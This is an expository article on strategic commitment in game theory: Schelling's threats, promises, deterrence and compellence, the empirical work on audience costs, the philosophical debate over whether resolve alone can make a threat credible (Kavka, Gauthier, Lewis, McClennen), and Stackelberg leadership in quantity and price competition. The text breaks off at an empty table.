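A threatened party can make a threat less frightening by sharing the risk with others. If two drivers dispute the right of way and one is fully and visibly insured against a crash, the other has to yield. The second driver cannot copy the tactic, because no company will offer insurance once the first has it. More realistically, unions that pool their strike funds each become less vulnerable to the cost of a strike. If the threatener has prepared only one large punishment, the threatened party may also be able to proceed in steps too small to justify it.

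Argument can also loosen a commitment. If a union has sworn to defend a wage based on "productivity", the employer can show that the word has several meanings, so that the union's members can no longer tell whether a given settlement breaks the pledge. This weakens the union if it meant to stand firm, but helps it if it was looking for a way to concede moderately. In the second case the employer has to accept the concession as consistent with the union's principles, not treat it as a sign that more will follow. After a threat has failed, both sides have a similar interest in undoing it, but they may disagree about how, because different methods lead to different outcomes.

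### Who can commit

Schelling's examples show how commitment could work, but they do not establish how often people use it deliberately. He admits that an observer can rarely tell whether a negotiator has used such a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident. Fontaine doubts that the reasoning carries over easily from allies to enemies. In the house sale, both parties want a deal and disagree only about the price, whereas enemies may not see negotiation as the normal way to deal with each other.

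Parties also differ in their opportunities to commit. A democratic government and a totalitarian one, for example, may differ in how far public opinion can bind them. Schelling calls it "a remarkable institutional fact" that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make commitments. Most available methods are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally possible. He concludes that it is mainly an empirical and institutional question who can commit, by what means, and with what assurance that the other side will understand. The buyer's bet on the house, for instance, depends on whether the local courts enforce bets.

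## Threats and promises, deterrence and compellence

Threats and promises both make one player's action depend on what another player does. The buyer's bet on the house was a simpler commitment because it fixed the most he would pay whatever the seller did. Schelling ends "An Essay on Bargaining" with a small game that shows when a player needs a simple commitment, a threat, a promise, or a threat and a promise together.

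### Four games between North and East

North chooses A or a, and East chooses B or b. Schelling varied the payoffs from one diagram to the next, and the numbers below fit the order of preferences in his first four. North's payoff comes first in each pair. Suppose North moves first and East sees his move, but East may be able to commit herself before he moves.

| Game | AB | Ab | aB | ab | East gets without commitment | East commits to | East then gets |
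|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | B, whatever North does | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | b if North picks a | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1 | b if North picks A | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 0 | 0 | B if North picks a, and b if he picks A | 3 |

Game 1 is ordinary bargaining. Without a commitment from East, North would pick A and leave her to accept a payoff of 1. If East has already committed to B, North gets 1 from a and nothing from A, so he picks a. Her commitment has the same effect as moving first.

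In game 2, East wants to keep North at A. He prefers a, because he can see that East would still choose B afterwards. Committing to B does not help her, because he already expects it. Committing to b whatever he does would make him choose A but leave her with 0. She needs to threaten b only in response to a. North then gets 2 from A and 0 from a, so he stays at A. East does not need to promise B after A, because it is already her best choice.

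A player can escape this threat, and end up better off, if complying becomes worse for him than having the threat carried out. If North's payoff at AB fell from 2 to −1, he would pick a even if he believed the threat, since 0 is better than −1. East would then have no reason to make the threat, and North would get 3 from aB instead of the original 2 from AB.

Game 3 is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating although both would be better off if neither cheated. East prefers B after either move, so North protects himself by picking a, and they get 1 each. If East can promise to choose b after A, North picks A and they get 3 each. She does not need to threaten B after a, because she would choose it anyway. If they had to choose at the same time, both would need to make binding promises.

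The only change in Game 4 is that East gets −1 instead of 1 at aB. She still prefers B after A, but after a she prefers b. North therefore expects 0 from A and 4 from a, so he picks a and East gets 0. Moving first would not help her either, because a is better for North against both B and b. The next table shows what each commitment would achieve.

| East commits to | Outcome if North picks A | Outcome if North picks a | North picks | Result |
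|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | a | 4, 0 |
| the threat only | 0, 4 | 1, −1 | a | 1, −1 |
| the promise only | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | a | 4, 0 |
| both | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | A | 3, 3 |

The threat without the promise is worse for East than no commitment. North knows that she would exploit him if he complied, so he defies her and she has to carry out the threat. If she makes both the threat and the promise, she commits herself to act against her own preference whichever move he makes. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of authorities who want spies or conspirators to come forward. A threat of relentless pursuit will not bring them in unless the authorities also promise immunity.

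North may comply without being certain that East will carry out her threat or keep her promise. Suppose he thinks she will carry out the threat with probability *q* and keep the promise with probability *s*. Picking A is worth 3*s* to him and picking a is worth 4 − 3*q*, so he complies if *q* + *s* is greater than 4/3. If he trusts the promise completely, he complies as long as *q* is above one third. If he gives each a probability of 0.6, he defies her.

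### What they cost, and how large they can be

When East's commitments work in game 4, she never carries out the threat, but she does have to keep the promise by accepting 3 when she could take 4. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, states the general rule: a threat is costly if it fails, and a promise is costly if it succeeds. (Whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that has already failed is a separate dispute.)

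A promise should be no larger than necessary because it must be kept if it works, whereas a threat that works does not have to be carried out, so making it larger adds no burden. Schelling argues that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. The threat of prison would deter people from overstaying at a parking meter if they believed it. This reasoning assumes that the threat will succeed. If it might fail, its size matters a great deal because the threatener may have to carry it out.

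A threat also need not hurt its target more than the person making it. Luce and Raiffa had suggested in their game theory textbook that a plausible threat must do so. Schelling replied that the target compares only two outcomes and does not count the threatener's losses. If East's payoff at ab in game 2 were −100, North would still stay at A as long as he believed she was bound to choose b. But a larger potential loss gives her more reason to avoid carrying out the threat, so she needs a stronger commitment.

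Threats and promises also differ in who should be able to cancel them. A threat is useless if its target can release the threatener from it, whereas the recipient of a promise can waive it. Schelling observes that corporations value the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could not bind itself to repay. People without such a right may have no way to make a mutually beneficial promise. For example, a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner and a prisoner who wants to promise silence may search desperately for a way to make that promise binding.

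Even an enforceable promise may concern something nobody can observe. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, so the buyer may have to make payment depend on whether the candidate wins. Threats have a similar problem. If a threat defines the forbidden act vaguely, the target can expect both sides to interpret the act generously once it has happened. Schelling therefore recommends attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, rather than to the intention to use it.

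### Warnings, assurances and formal definitions

Someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is usually describing what they would want to do anyway, which Schelling calls a warning. If they say they will shoot, they are making a threat, because they would probably prefer not to shoot when the time came. A warning can change behaviour as much as a threat can, but the person giving it only has to convey information and does not have to bind themselves. East's statement that she will choose B after a is a warning in game 3 and a threat in game 4.

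*A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (Klein and O'Flaherty, 1993) treats these ideas formally. *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* (van Rooij and Franke, 2012) draws on that treatment and models a commitment as cutting branches from the game tree. In game 4, East cuts off b after a and B after A, which leaves her one action after each. A commitment is a sensible way to influence another player only if that player believes it, it is worth the expected loss in payoff, and it is enough to change that player's choice.

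By their test, a threat makes sense if both players prefer compliance without punishment to defiance with punishment. East's threat in game 4 passes, because Ab gives them 3 each and aB gives them 1 and −1. But the threat fails on its own because the test assumes that North will escape harm if he complies, and East would exploit him. Van Rooij and Franke argue that listeners normally infer that compliance brings safety, so "if you don't give me your wallet, I will punish you" also conveys that handing over the wallet will prevent harm. In game 4, East has to ensure that North will be safe if he complies.

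The word "assurance" has two meanings here. Van Rooij and Franke use it for the positive counterpart of a warning, a statement that one will do something welcome, with no commitment behind it. Schelling uses it in *Arms and Influence* for the other half of a threat, the guarantee that compliance will prevent the harm. That guarantee may need as much commitment as the threat itself.

Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) examines extortion when the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to refraining if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would cost the threatener something, the victim need not pay. If it would benefit the threatener, he may take the money and do it anyway. Success then depends on whether he can repeat the demand, since a blackmailer has a reason to keep the secret only while he expects further payments.

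The word "threat" is also ambiguous. *Credible Threats* (2025) uses it mainly for a message, but notes that others use it for a choice that would hurt another player. In the entry game, the incumbent's announcement is a threat in the first sense and the price war is a threat in the second. Selten's test applies to the price war. In the paper's own theory of messages, payoffs can depend on players' beliefs, unlike in ordinary game trees.

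### Leaving something to chance

Some threats are too terrible to carry out and too large to divide into steps. A nuclear power would struggle to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small island. Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of war instead. For this threat to work, each side need only believe that events might get out of control, even if neither thinks the other would choose war.

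Suppose a country would gain 10 by seizing an island, and keeping the island is worth 20 to its present owner. A nuclear war would leave either of them 1,000 worse off than holding the island in peace. If seizing the island creates a risk *r* of war, the attacker's expected payoff is 10 − 1,000*r*, so the risk deters the attack if *r* is above 1%. If running the risk would make the attacker withdraw, the owner is willing to run it as long as 1,000*r* is less than 20, which means *r* must be below 2%.

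| Risk of war | Attacker's expected payoff | Owner's expected loss, against a stake of 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | too small to deter |
| 1.5% | −5 | 15 | deters, and the owner would run it |
| 5% | −40 | 50 | would deter, but the owner would not run it |
| 100% | −990 | 1,000 | would deter, but the owner would not run it |

In general, for the threat to work, the risk times the target's loss must exceed the target's gain from defying, and the risk times the threatener's loss must be less than the threatener's stake. If the attacker valued the island at 30, only a risk above 3% would deter it, but the owner would not accept a risk above 2%. When both sides would lose equally in a war, a usable risk exists only if the owner values the island more than the attacker does.

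Even an owner that could commit to certain war would do better to threaten a small risk of war if the attacker might make a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker misunderstands the threat and seizes the island anyway. Either threat then keeps the island 90% of the time, but the threat of certain war leads to nuclear war the other 10%. On average, that threat leaves the owner 80 worse off than giving up the island would, while a threat of a 1.5% risk leaves it about 16.5 better off.

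The risk of war has to be real and partly outside the threatener's control. If the threatener could still decide at the last moment, the attacker would expect it to decide against war. Schelling imagines a box that its owner cannot switch off, with a roulette wheel inside that might start a war on any given day. Real crises are less exact versions of this. A limited war may raise the chance of a general war through panic, false alarms or misread intentions, even if both governments are careful. Sending troops to resist an invasion can therefore deter an enemy that expects to defeat them.

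Surviving such a risk does not show that it was imaginary. Schelling compares brinkmanship to standing on a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where nobody knows exactly when they will slip, rather than to standing at the edge of a cliff and deciding whether to jump.

Sometimes the threatener must start running the risk before the other side can comply. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. The driver has to drive dangerously while the hitchhiker decides. The driver can tolerate this only because at some speeds a crash is possible but unlikely.

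### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Deterrence means keeping someone from starting an action. The country eyeing the island, for example, only has to leave it alone, whereas the hitchhiker has to do something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to bring about an action or reverse one, and *Arms and Influence* gives several reasons why such threats are harder to make.

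The most basic difference between deterrence and compellence is who has to act. If one driver parks across a road, the other must decide whether to hit the car. To force the parked car out of the way, the other driver would have to speed up until it is too late to stop. A deterrer can prepare and wait, but a compeller often has to begin the punishment and continue until the target gives in. The compeller must therefore be able to bear the punishment too. The punishment must also leave the target something to save, so a pirate who wants to learn where his captive's money is can't start by killing him.

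A deterrent threat can last indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline, or the target can simply delay. Slantchev criticises the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson for not setting one during the Cuban missile crisis. When the Soviet Union said it would answer a question about its missiles in due course, Stevenson said he was ready to wait until hell froze over, though the missiles might have been ready to fire by then. The deadline must also allow enough time to comply. If the owner of the island has already lost it and creates a 0.5% risk of war each week until the occupiers leave, the total risk reaches almost 2% after four weeks, which is the most the owner was willing to accept at the outset. The threat is therefore badly designed if the occupiers need two months to withdraw.

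Compellent demands are harder to define than deterrent ones. "Stay where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. The target may also suspect that giving way will lead to further demands. A deterrer shows every day that it will not attack a neighbour who stays put, whereas a compeller has to convince the target of what it will do after the target complies.

Slantchev concludes that threats are usually better suited to deterrence and promises to compellence. A state that pays a rival not to attack must keep paying for as long as the rival complies, and the payments may make the rival stronger. Promising North Korea aid if it dismantles its nuclear programme gives it a reason to provide evidence that it has done so, although it might still cheat.

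Pressure that builds slowly can avoid some of these difficulties. In June 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the plans of their allies, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman cut off American supplies to the French army until it withdrew. France depended on those supplies and gave way without a fight.

Deterrent threats can be evaded in small steps, which Schelling calls salami tactics. For example, a child told not to go into the water puts its feet in, then stands up, then begins to wade. Slantchev describes American troops in Cold War Europe as a partial answer. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but an invader would have needed a large and unmistakable attack to overcome them, and their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out.

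Deterrence and compellence are often hard to distinguish during a conflict. Getting an opponent to stop something already under way, such as a blockade, has most of the difficulties of compellence, even though the demand is only to stop. The United States tried to deter the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba, and when that failed it had to compel their removal.

### What the record shows

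Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) describes a dataset of 210 episodes in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. The threats succeeded in roughly three or four cases out of ten, depending on how strictly one defines success. This rate is not directly comparable to a success rate for deterrence, because most successful deterrence leaves no crisis to count.

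Imagine 100 states that would each like to seize territory from a neighbour. The neighbours' known defences discourage 80 of them. The other 20 prepare to attack, and last-minute threats stop 5. A dataset of crises would record 5 successes out of 20, although deterrence had worked in 85 cases out of 100. In the real world, it is also unclear how many of the states that never prepared to attack wanted to. Selection affects the data on compellent threats too. A government that expects to give in may do so before anyone makes an explicit threat, so the data contain a disproportionate number of stubborn targets. Governments may also avoid making threats they expect to fail. The low success rate of compellent threats is therefore consistent with Schelling's argument but does not establish it.

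Researchers have also studied how states make threats believable. James Fearon proposed in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who threaten publicly and then back down incur "audience costs", because their own citizens punish them. These costs work like the incumbent's fine for yielding in the entry game. In Fearon's model they rise as a crisis continues, and the side that can generate larger ones is less likely to back down. He expected this to favour democracies. Audience costs can also lead to war, because they may grow so high for both governments that neither will back down.

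Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares this way of tying one's hands with sinking costs, which means spending money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Suppose that a leader who would not fight for an ally would still gain 4 if a rival left the ally alone. Spending 3 on mobilisation would not convince the rival, because even this leader would gain from the bluff. A leader who would fight must therefore spend at least 4, and loses that money even if the signal works. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing if the rival stays away. Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

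In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether citizens punish leaders who make empty threats. He asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the empty threat, and it rose further if he had escalated before backing down. The experiment isolates the effect of the threat well, but the respondents were judging an imaginary crisis in which the broken commitment was unusually clear.

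In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and reported hardly any sign of them. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would clearly commit them, and the public cared more about whether the policy was right than whether it matched what leaders had said earlier. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to reason about democratic audiences as the theory requires. However, if leaders avoid threats because they fear audience costs, the rarity of punishment does not prove that the costs are small.

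In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Sechser argued that the datasets behind earlier support for democracies' predicted advantage contained few successful democratic threats. Sechser's own data did not show that democracies' threats worked more often. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger questioned what Tomz's comparison measures. They separated disapproval of a president for breaking his word from disapproval for threatening force at all. Some of the apparent punishment for inconsistency came from people who disliked the original threat, and a president can't avoid their disapproval by carrying out the threat.

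## Whether resolve alone can make a threat credible

The commitments described so far rely on something besides the player's own decision, such as a contract, money already spent or an audience that punishes retreat. An incumbent with none of these could try just making up its mind to fight. If it succeeded and the entrant knew, the incumbent would get the full 5 without buying equipment or finding anyone to hold a bet. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player can commit itself by resolve alone.

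### Intending what one has no reason to do

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, so the nation has to intend to retaliate. Yet if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people. It therefore seems right for the nation to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

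The same puzzle arises for self-interest. A small country may deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resisting would be suicidal. Kavka explains that an intention is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. People usually have the same reasons for both. But a country forms a deterrent intention hoping never to act on it, so its reasons for forming the intention are not reasons to retaliate.

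Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral agent could not form the intention to retaliate. Such an agent intends only what it thinks it has reason to do, and gritting its teeth and pledging to retaliate does not change those reasons. The agent would have to change itself, for example through a programme of re-education that left it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Changing oneself in this way resembles handing the decision to a vengeful ally or an automatic machine, except that the person who will retaliate is one's own future self.

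*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case with no opponent. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects whether they have the intention, and if they do, they are paid in the morning, before they are due to drink. They may then change their mind. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to punish a failure to drink, and tricks such as hypnosis.

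Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking the toxin can only make them ill. Someone who realises this at midnight expects not to drink it, and so does not intend to. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to. The incumbent has the same difficulty, because it has a good reason to intend to fight but will have no reason to fight.

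### If the policy is rational, so is the fight

David Gauthier took the opposite view in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is also rational to carry it out, even if retaliating would otherwise be irrational. A rational agent can then intend to retaliate, because it expects to have a reason to do so. Dworkin similarly argued in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that if a threat is morally legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate moral justification.

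Whether the incumbent should adopt a policy of fighting depends on how likely the policy is to fail to deter entry. Suppose the entrant believes the policy but still enters with probability *p*, perhaps because it misjudges its own strength. The policy is then worth 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 2 from yielding if *p* is below 0.6. The break-even point is the same for an outside commitment.

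In general, suppose a successful threat yields *W*, giving way yields *A*, and carrying out the threat yields *F*, where *F* < *A* < *W*. The threat is worth making if *p*, the probability of having to carry it out, is below (*W* − *A*)/(*W* − *F*). If a price war cost the incumbent 10 instead of leaving it with 0, the break-even probability would fall from 60% to 20%. If it cost 95, the probability would fall to 3%.

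Now suppose that *p* is 0.2, so the policy is worth 4 in advance, and the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent can no longer get 5. It can fight and get 0, or yield and get 2. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) restates the rule he had previously defended for this situation. Under this rule, the incumbent should fight if it still thinks its original decision was rational given what it knew at the time. It may reconsider if circumstances differ from those it planned for, but it planned for the possibility that the threat would fail.

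Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment ensures retaliation. In the entry game, a policy of fighting is worth 4 only if the entrant usually believes the threat. If the entrant expects a rational incumbent to yield, it always enters, and the policy is worth 0. The calculation shows that resolve would be useful if others believed in it, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe in it.

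Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepts that forming the intention to retaliate may be rational but denies that this makes retaliation rational. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis answers that forming an intention and retaliating later are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong, even if the first causes the second. On this view, the incumbent should become a firm that fights entry, if it can. If the entrant then comes in, the incumbent may well fight, even though fighting would be a mistake.

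Lewis also doubts that this problem arises in actual nuclear deterrence. A commander whose country had just suffered a nuclear attack would not know how much of it was left, or whether a counterattack might still save the rest. Intending to retaliate only where it might do some good would be frightening enough to deter an enemy. The entry game has no such uncertainty, since both firms know that fighting can only make the incumbent worse off.

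### Keeping assurances and dropping failed threats

By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his earlier view. He considers two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crop ripens second will help the other only if she expects help in return, and she can tell whether his assurance is sincere. Once she has helped him, he would do better not to help her, because he is about to retire to Florida and does not care what his neighbours think.

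Gauthier argues that the first farmer should still help. If he could not sincerely promise help, he would have to harvest alone, which is worse for him than giving and receiving help. He would do better still by promising sincerely and then cheating, but he cannot plan this, because someone who plans to cheat is not sincere. So Gauthier proposes that a rational agent should carry out a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than never having made the commitment.

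| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result of breaking it | Result of never making it | Gauthier's 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To return a neighbour's help | shared work on both harvests | help with his own harvest at no cost | harvesting alone | keep it |
| To drink the toxin | a million dollars and a day's illness | a million dollars | no money and no illness | keep it |
| To fight an entrant | 0 | 2 | 2 | drop it |

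For those who think it mad to drink the toxin, Gauthier imagines a device that would force them to. The person spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in their mouth, and a timer releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this arrangement, it would earn the person a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational to make up one's mind to drink the toxin, which earns the same money without the uncomfortable night. Kavka could agree that making up one's mind would be better and still deny that anyone can do it.

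The threat to fight fails Gauthier's test because the incumbent has to carry it out only if it fails to deter entry. The farmer has already got what he wanted from his assurance when he has to return his neighbour's help, whereas an incumbent that has to fight has learned that making the threat was a mistake, however reasonable the gamble looked beforehand. If the incumbent foresees that it will yield for this reason, it cannot sincerely threaten to fight.

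The test also rules out some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, a neighbour gets 10 if she helps the farmer and he helps her, 0 if he does not return her help, and 9 if she does not help him. The farmer gets 5 if she does not help. If they help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and he learns which before his turn to help. An unconditional assurance would be worth an expected 6.4 to him. But under the test he would break it if his payoff would be 0, so his neighbour expects only 8 from helping and declines, which leaves him with 5.

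Gauthier's partial solution is to judge policies instead of single threats. Suppose the incumbent faces a different entrant in each of ten towns. If it always yields, it gets 20 in total. If it has a policy of fighting, each entrant comes in with probability 0.2, so it expects 4 per town. If the first entrant comes in, fighting gets the incumbent nothing in that town, but it still expects 36 from the other nine. It is better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so it should fight, even if nobody else will hear about it.

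A critic will point out that yielding in the first town and fighting in the others would be worth 38. Gauthier answers that yielding is incompatible with the policy the incumbent sincerely adopted. A policy can still fail his test, though. If the first six entrants all come in, the incumbent expects only 16 from the remaining four towns, so it has no reason to fight the sixth. For the same reason, no policy can include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would do the agent more harm if carried out than the policy could do it good. He admits that a rational agent may therefore be unable to make a threat that would have saved it. He also suspects that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them.

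### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended a more general kind of resolve in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished several ways of handling a plan that the chooser will later want to abandon. A myopic chooser starts the plan and then abandons it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and considers only plans they would carry out, which is how a player reasons under backward induction. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because they have adopted it.

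McClennen argues on practical grounds that resolute choosers can do better than sophisticated ones by their own standards, without paying for outside devices. In the entry game, a sophisticated incumbent gets 2, or 2.5 if it can deter entry by spending 2.5 on equipment. A resolute incumbent gets 5 if the entrant believes it and stays out. The argument is less persuasive once the entrant has come in, because the incumbent then gains nothing from being resolute.

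A common objection is that resolve must change either the incumbent's preferences or its options. If having a plan makes the incumbent prefer to fight, yielding is no longer worth 2 to it, and its resolve works like a fine of more than 2 for yielding. If resolve makes it unable to yield, the game tree needs an extra move in which it binds itself. In both cases, the incumbent is doing what is best for it in a different game. If neither its preferences nor its options have changed, an incumbent that fights is choosing 0 when it could have 2. A defender of resolute choice can reply that a plan may give someone a reason to act without changing how much they like each outcome. This reply requires a narrower idea of payoffs than the usual one in game theory, where payoffs include everything the player cares about.

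MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, defends the change in preferences. He argues that neither of Gauthier's theories makes threats or assurances rational. In his view, a theory can do so only if it can be rational to revise one's aims when this serves the aims one already has. A prisoner who wants to make a believable promise to cooperate, for example, has to start caring more about keeping promises than about a shorter sentence. Lewis had considered a similar idea but was less convinced. Someone who implants in themselves a desire to retaliate satisfies that desire by retaliating, but if it conflicts with their other desires, the act is rational only in a minimal sense.

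### What the entrant would need to know

These views lead to different expectations about a single threat to fight that has failed.

| View | What the incumbent does after entry |
|---|---|
| Kavka | Yields if it is still rational, since it never truly intended to fight; fights only if it has changed itself |
| Lewis | May fight if it managed to form the intention, but fighting is irrational |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Fights, and is rational to do so if the threat was a good gamble |
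| Gauthier in 1994 | Yields, unless the threat belongs to a wider policy that is still worth having |
| McClennen | Fights, because that was the plan |
| MacIntosh | Fights if it has revised its aims, because it now prefers to |

An entrant that knows the incumbent is rational therefore still cannot predict its behavior without knowing which kind of rationality it has. As before, simply announcing a firm resolve does not help. Fileva points out that Schelling was less interested in whether people should keep their commitments than in when others have good reason to believe they will. Someone can keep a promise and still fail to influence anyone with it. This is expensive for a resolute incumbent, because it has to fight any entrant that did not believe it.

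The billionaire in the toxin puzzle avoids this problem by using a perfect scanner. Wapner, who analyses a version with an imperfect lie detector, reports estimates that real methods correctly identify about 70–80% of truthful statements and a similar share of lies. Suppose a test passes 75% of incumbents that intend to fight and 25% of those that do not, and the entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above two thirds. A pass will keep the entrant out only if it already thought the chance was above 40%. If its initial estimate was 20%, a pass would raise it to about 43%, and the entrant would still enter.

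Even a perfect scanner would show only what the incumbent intends now, and the incumbent might change its mind after entry. Better evidence would be an earlier case in which its threat failed and it fought at a loss with nothing further to gain, for instance in a market it was about to leave. A fight in front of other potential entrants is weaker evidence of resolve, because an incumbent that chooses its best option afresh after each entry might also fight to discourage them. If the incumbent's threats have always worked, nobody has seen what it does when one fails, so an entrant would need some way to inspect how it makes decisions. This may be possible if the incumbent is a program with readable source code.

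## Moving first in quantity and price competition

In von Stackelberg's model of a duopoly, a market with two firms, the leader fixes its quantity first, and the follower observes that quantity before choosing its own. The leader does not have to convince the follower that it will stick to its quantity, because it can no longer change it, just as a firm cannot change how much it has already produced.

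### A leader in quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quantities they produce. Firm 2 earns *q*₂(120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), so its best reply to *q*₁ is (120 − *q*₁)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, their quantities are best replies to each other only when both produce 40. This is the Cournot equilibrium, in which the price is 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

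If firm 1 moves first, it knows that firm 2 will produce (120 − *q*₁)/2. Putting that into the price gives firm 1 a profit of *q*₁(60 − *q*₁/2), which is largest when it produces 60. The follower then produces 30.

| | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Firm 1 leads | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
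| Firm 1 leads, then revises unexpectedly | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| Both commit to 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with simultaneous choice, commitment raises the leader's profit by 200 and lowers the follower's by 700. The follower might threaten to produce 60 unless the leader keeps to 40, but this threat fails Selten's test. Once the leader has produced 60, the follower earns nothing by carrying out the threat and 900 by producing 30.

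The leader would also like to change its output once the follower has fixed its own at 30, since its best reply would then be 45, which would earn it 2,025. But the follower produces only 30 because it expects the leader to stay at 60. If the leader could revise after seeing the follower's final quantity, the follower would in effect move first and would produce 60 itself. If both made their final choices at the same time, the leader's announcement of 60 would make no difference and each would produce 40. The leader's advantage therefore depends on its being unable to revise and on the follower seeing its quantity accurately. Unlike an incumbent that deters entry in the entry game and so never has to fight, a Stackelberg leader has to carry out its commitment, producing more than it would like once the follower has chosen.

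If both firms try to lead, they produce 120 between them and the price falls to zero. A firm that must either commit to 60 or wait should commit only if it thinks the chance of its rival also committing is below 2/11, or about 18%.

### A leader in prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead. Firm 1 sells 120 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ units, firm 2 sells 120 − 2*p*₂ + *p*₁, and production is still free. Firm 1's best reply to *p*₂ is (120 + *p*₂)/4. If they choose at the same time, each charges 40, sells 80 units and earns 3,200.

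A leader that charges *p*₁ expects the follower to charge (120 + *p*₁)/4, so it earns *p*₁(150 − 1.75*p*₁). It does best by charging about 42.9, and the follower charges about 40.7. The leader sells 75 units and earns about 3,214, while the follower sells about 81 and earns about 3,315. Compared with choosing prices simultaneously, the leader earns about 14 more and the follower about 115 more.

For identical firms, van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, explain this ranking with a short chain of comparisons. With the numbers above, it goes as follows:

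1. The follower could match the leader's price of 42.9 and earn 3,306. It chooses 40.7 because that earns more.
2. If the follower did match the price, the leader would also earn 3,306. It earns less than this because the follower undercuts it.
3. The leader still earns more than 3,200, because it could have charged 40 and got the same result as under simultaneous choice.

The price leader would also like to revise its price once the follower has fixed its own. Firm 1 would then do best to cut its price to about 40.2 and earn 3,229, and its commitment consists of not making that cut. But there is little danger in both firms committing, because if both set the leader's price of 42.9, each earns 3,306, more than if neither had tried to lead.

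### Strategic substitutes and complements

The quantity leader gains by acting aggressively, which makes its rival produce less, whereas the price leader gains by acting gently, which makes its rival charge more. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; published as a journal article in 1985) expresses this difference in terms of marginal profitability, which here means what a firm gains by becoming slightly more aggressive. Products are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm, such as a higher quantity or a lower price, lowers the other's marginal profitability, and strategic complements if such play raises it.

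In the quantity game, each extra unit from firm 1 makes firm 2 cut its own output by half a unit, so the products are strategic substitutes. In the price game, a cut of 1 by firm 1 makes firm 2 cut its price by a quarter, so they are strategic complements. Small changes from the simultaneous equilibrium show why these responses matter:

| Firm 1's change | Its gain if firm 2 does not respond | Firm 2's best reply | Its gain after that reply |
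|---|---|---|---|
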